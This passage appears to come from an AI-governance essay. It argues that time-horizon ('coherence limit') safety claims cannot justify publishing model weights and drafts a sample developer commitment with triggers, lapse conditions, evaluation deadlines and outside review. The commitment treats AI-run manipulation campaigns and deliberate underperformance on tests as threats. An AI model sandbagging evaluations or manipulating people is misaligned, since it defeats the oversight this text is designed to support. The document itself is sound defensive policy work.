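Triggers and re-evaluation dates don't work for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't restrict or withdraw it. R is then effectively infinite, and the formula gives a trigger of zero. The developer has to decide once, before release, whether the claim will hold under any harness and any further training that anyone might add.

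A released model doesn't improve by itself, but anyone can build better harnesses for it or retrain it on long tasks. If later harnesses could repair nine out of ten fatal errors, the model's horizon would grow by a factor (k) of 10. Keeping the success rate of a 160-hour campaign below 0.1% would then require a horizon at release of less than about 1.6 hours, on the favourable constant-hazard assumption. Retraining could raise k further, with no obvious upper limit. A coherence limit therefore can't support releasing the weights, though it might support delaying release while defences improve.

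### A sample commitment

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes reusable templates for managing updates and redeployment. For a coherence limit, the central commitment could be short. The version below is for a system that the developer hosts itself. It assumes the 160-hour campaign and the constant-hazard model. A developer who expects a thicker tail than that model gives would need a much lower trigger.

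> The developer claims that this system, acting without a human accomplice, would succeed in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts at a manipulation campaign requiring at least 160 hours of skilled work. The claim covers the harness, memory and permissions listed in Annex A, and extends to later versions of the model only until it lapses. It lapses three months after the latest horizon test unless the developer renews it by rerunning every test in Annex B and recalculating the trigger with the latest published doubling time. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the system's 50% time horizon reaches 2.5 hours, or the limit of what the test can measure, the developer will start a full evaluation within seven days, finish it within four months and have the safeguards in Annex C working within a further two months. The developer will also repeat the horizon test within 14 days if any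 public model sets a new record. The developer will not add unprompted messages, memory between sessions, a new harness, wider account access or further training on long tasks until the changed system has passed the tests in Annex B. The claim lapses immediately if testers find signs of deliberate underperformance, or if a controlled study or confirmed incident shows that a comparable system can cause the harm alone, whether in one conversation or over a campaign. Within 24 hours of the claim lapsing, the developer will switch off unprompted messages and memory between sessions, and will keep them off until it renews the claim or an outside evaluator confirms that the safeguards in Annex C work against the current system. The head of safety, who has no responsibility for the product's revenue, decides on renewal. The outside evaluator may publish whether a trigger has fired and whether it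 agrees with the renewal decision, even if the evidence remains confidential. While the claim is in force, the developer may lower the trigger or shorten the deadlines, but may not raise or extend them. The developer will not cite this claim as a reason to publish the model's weights.
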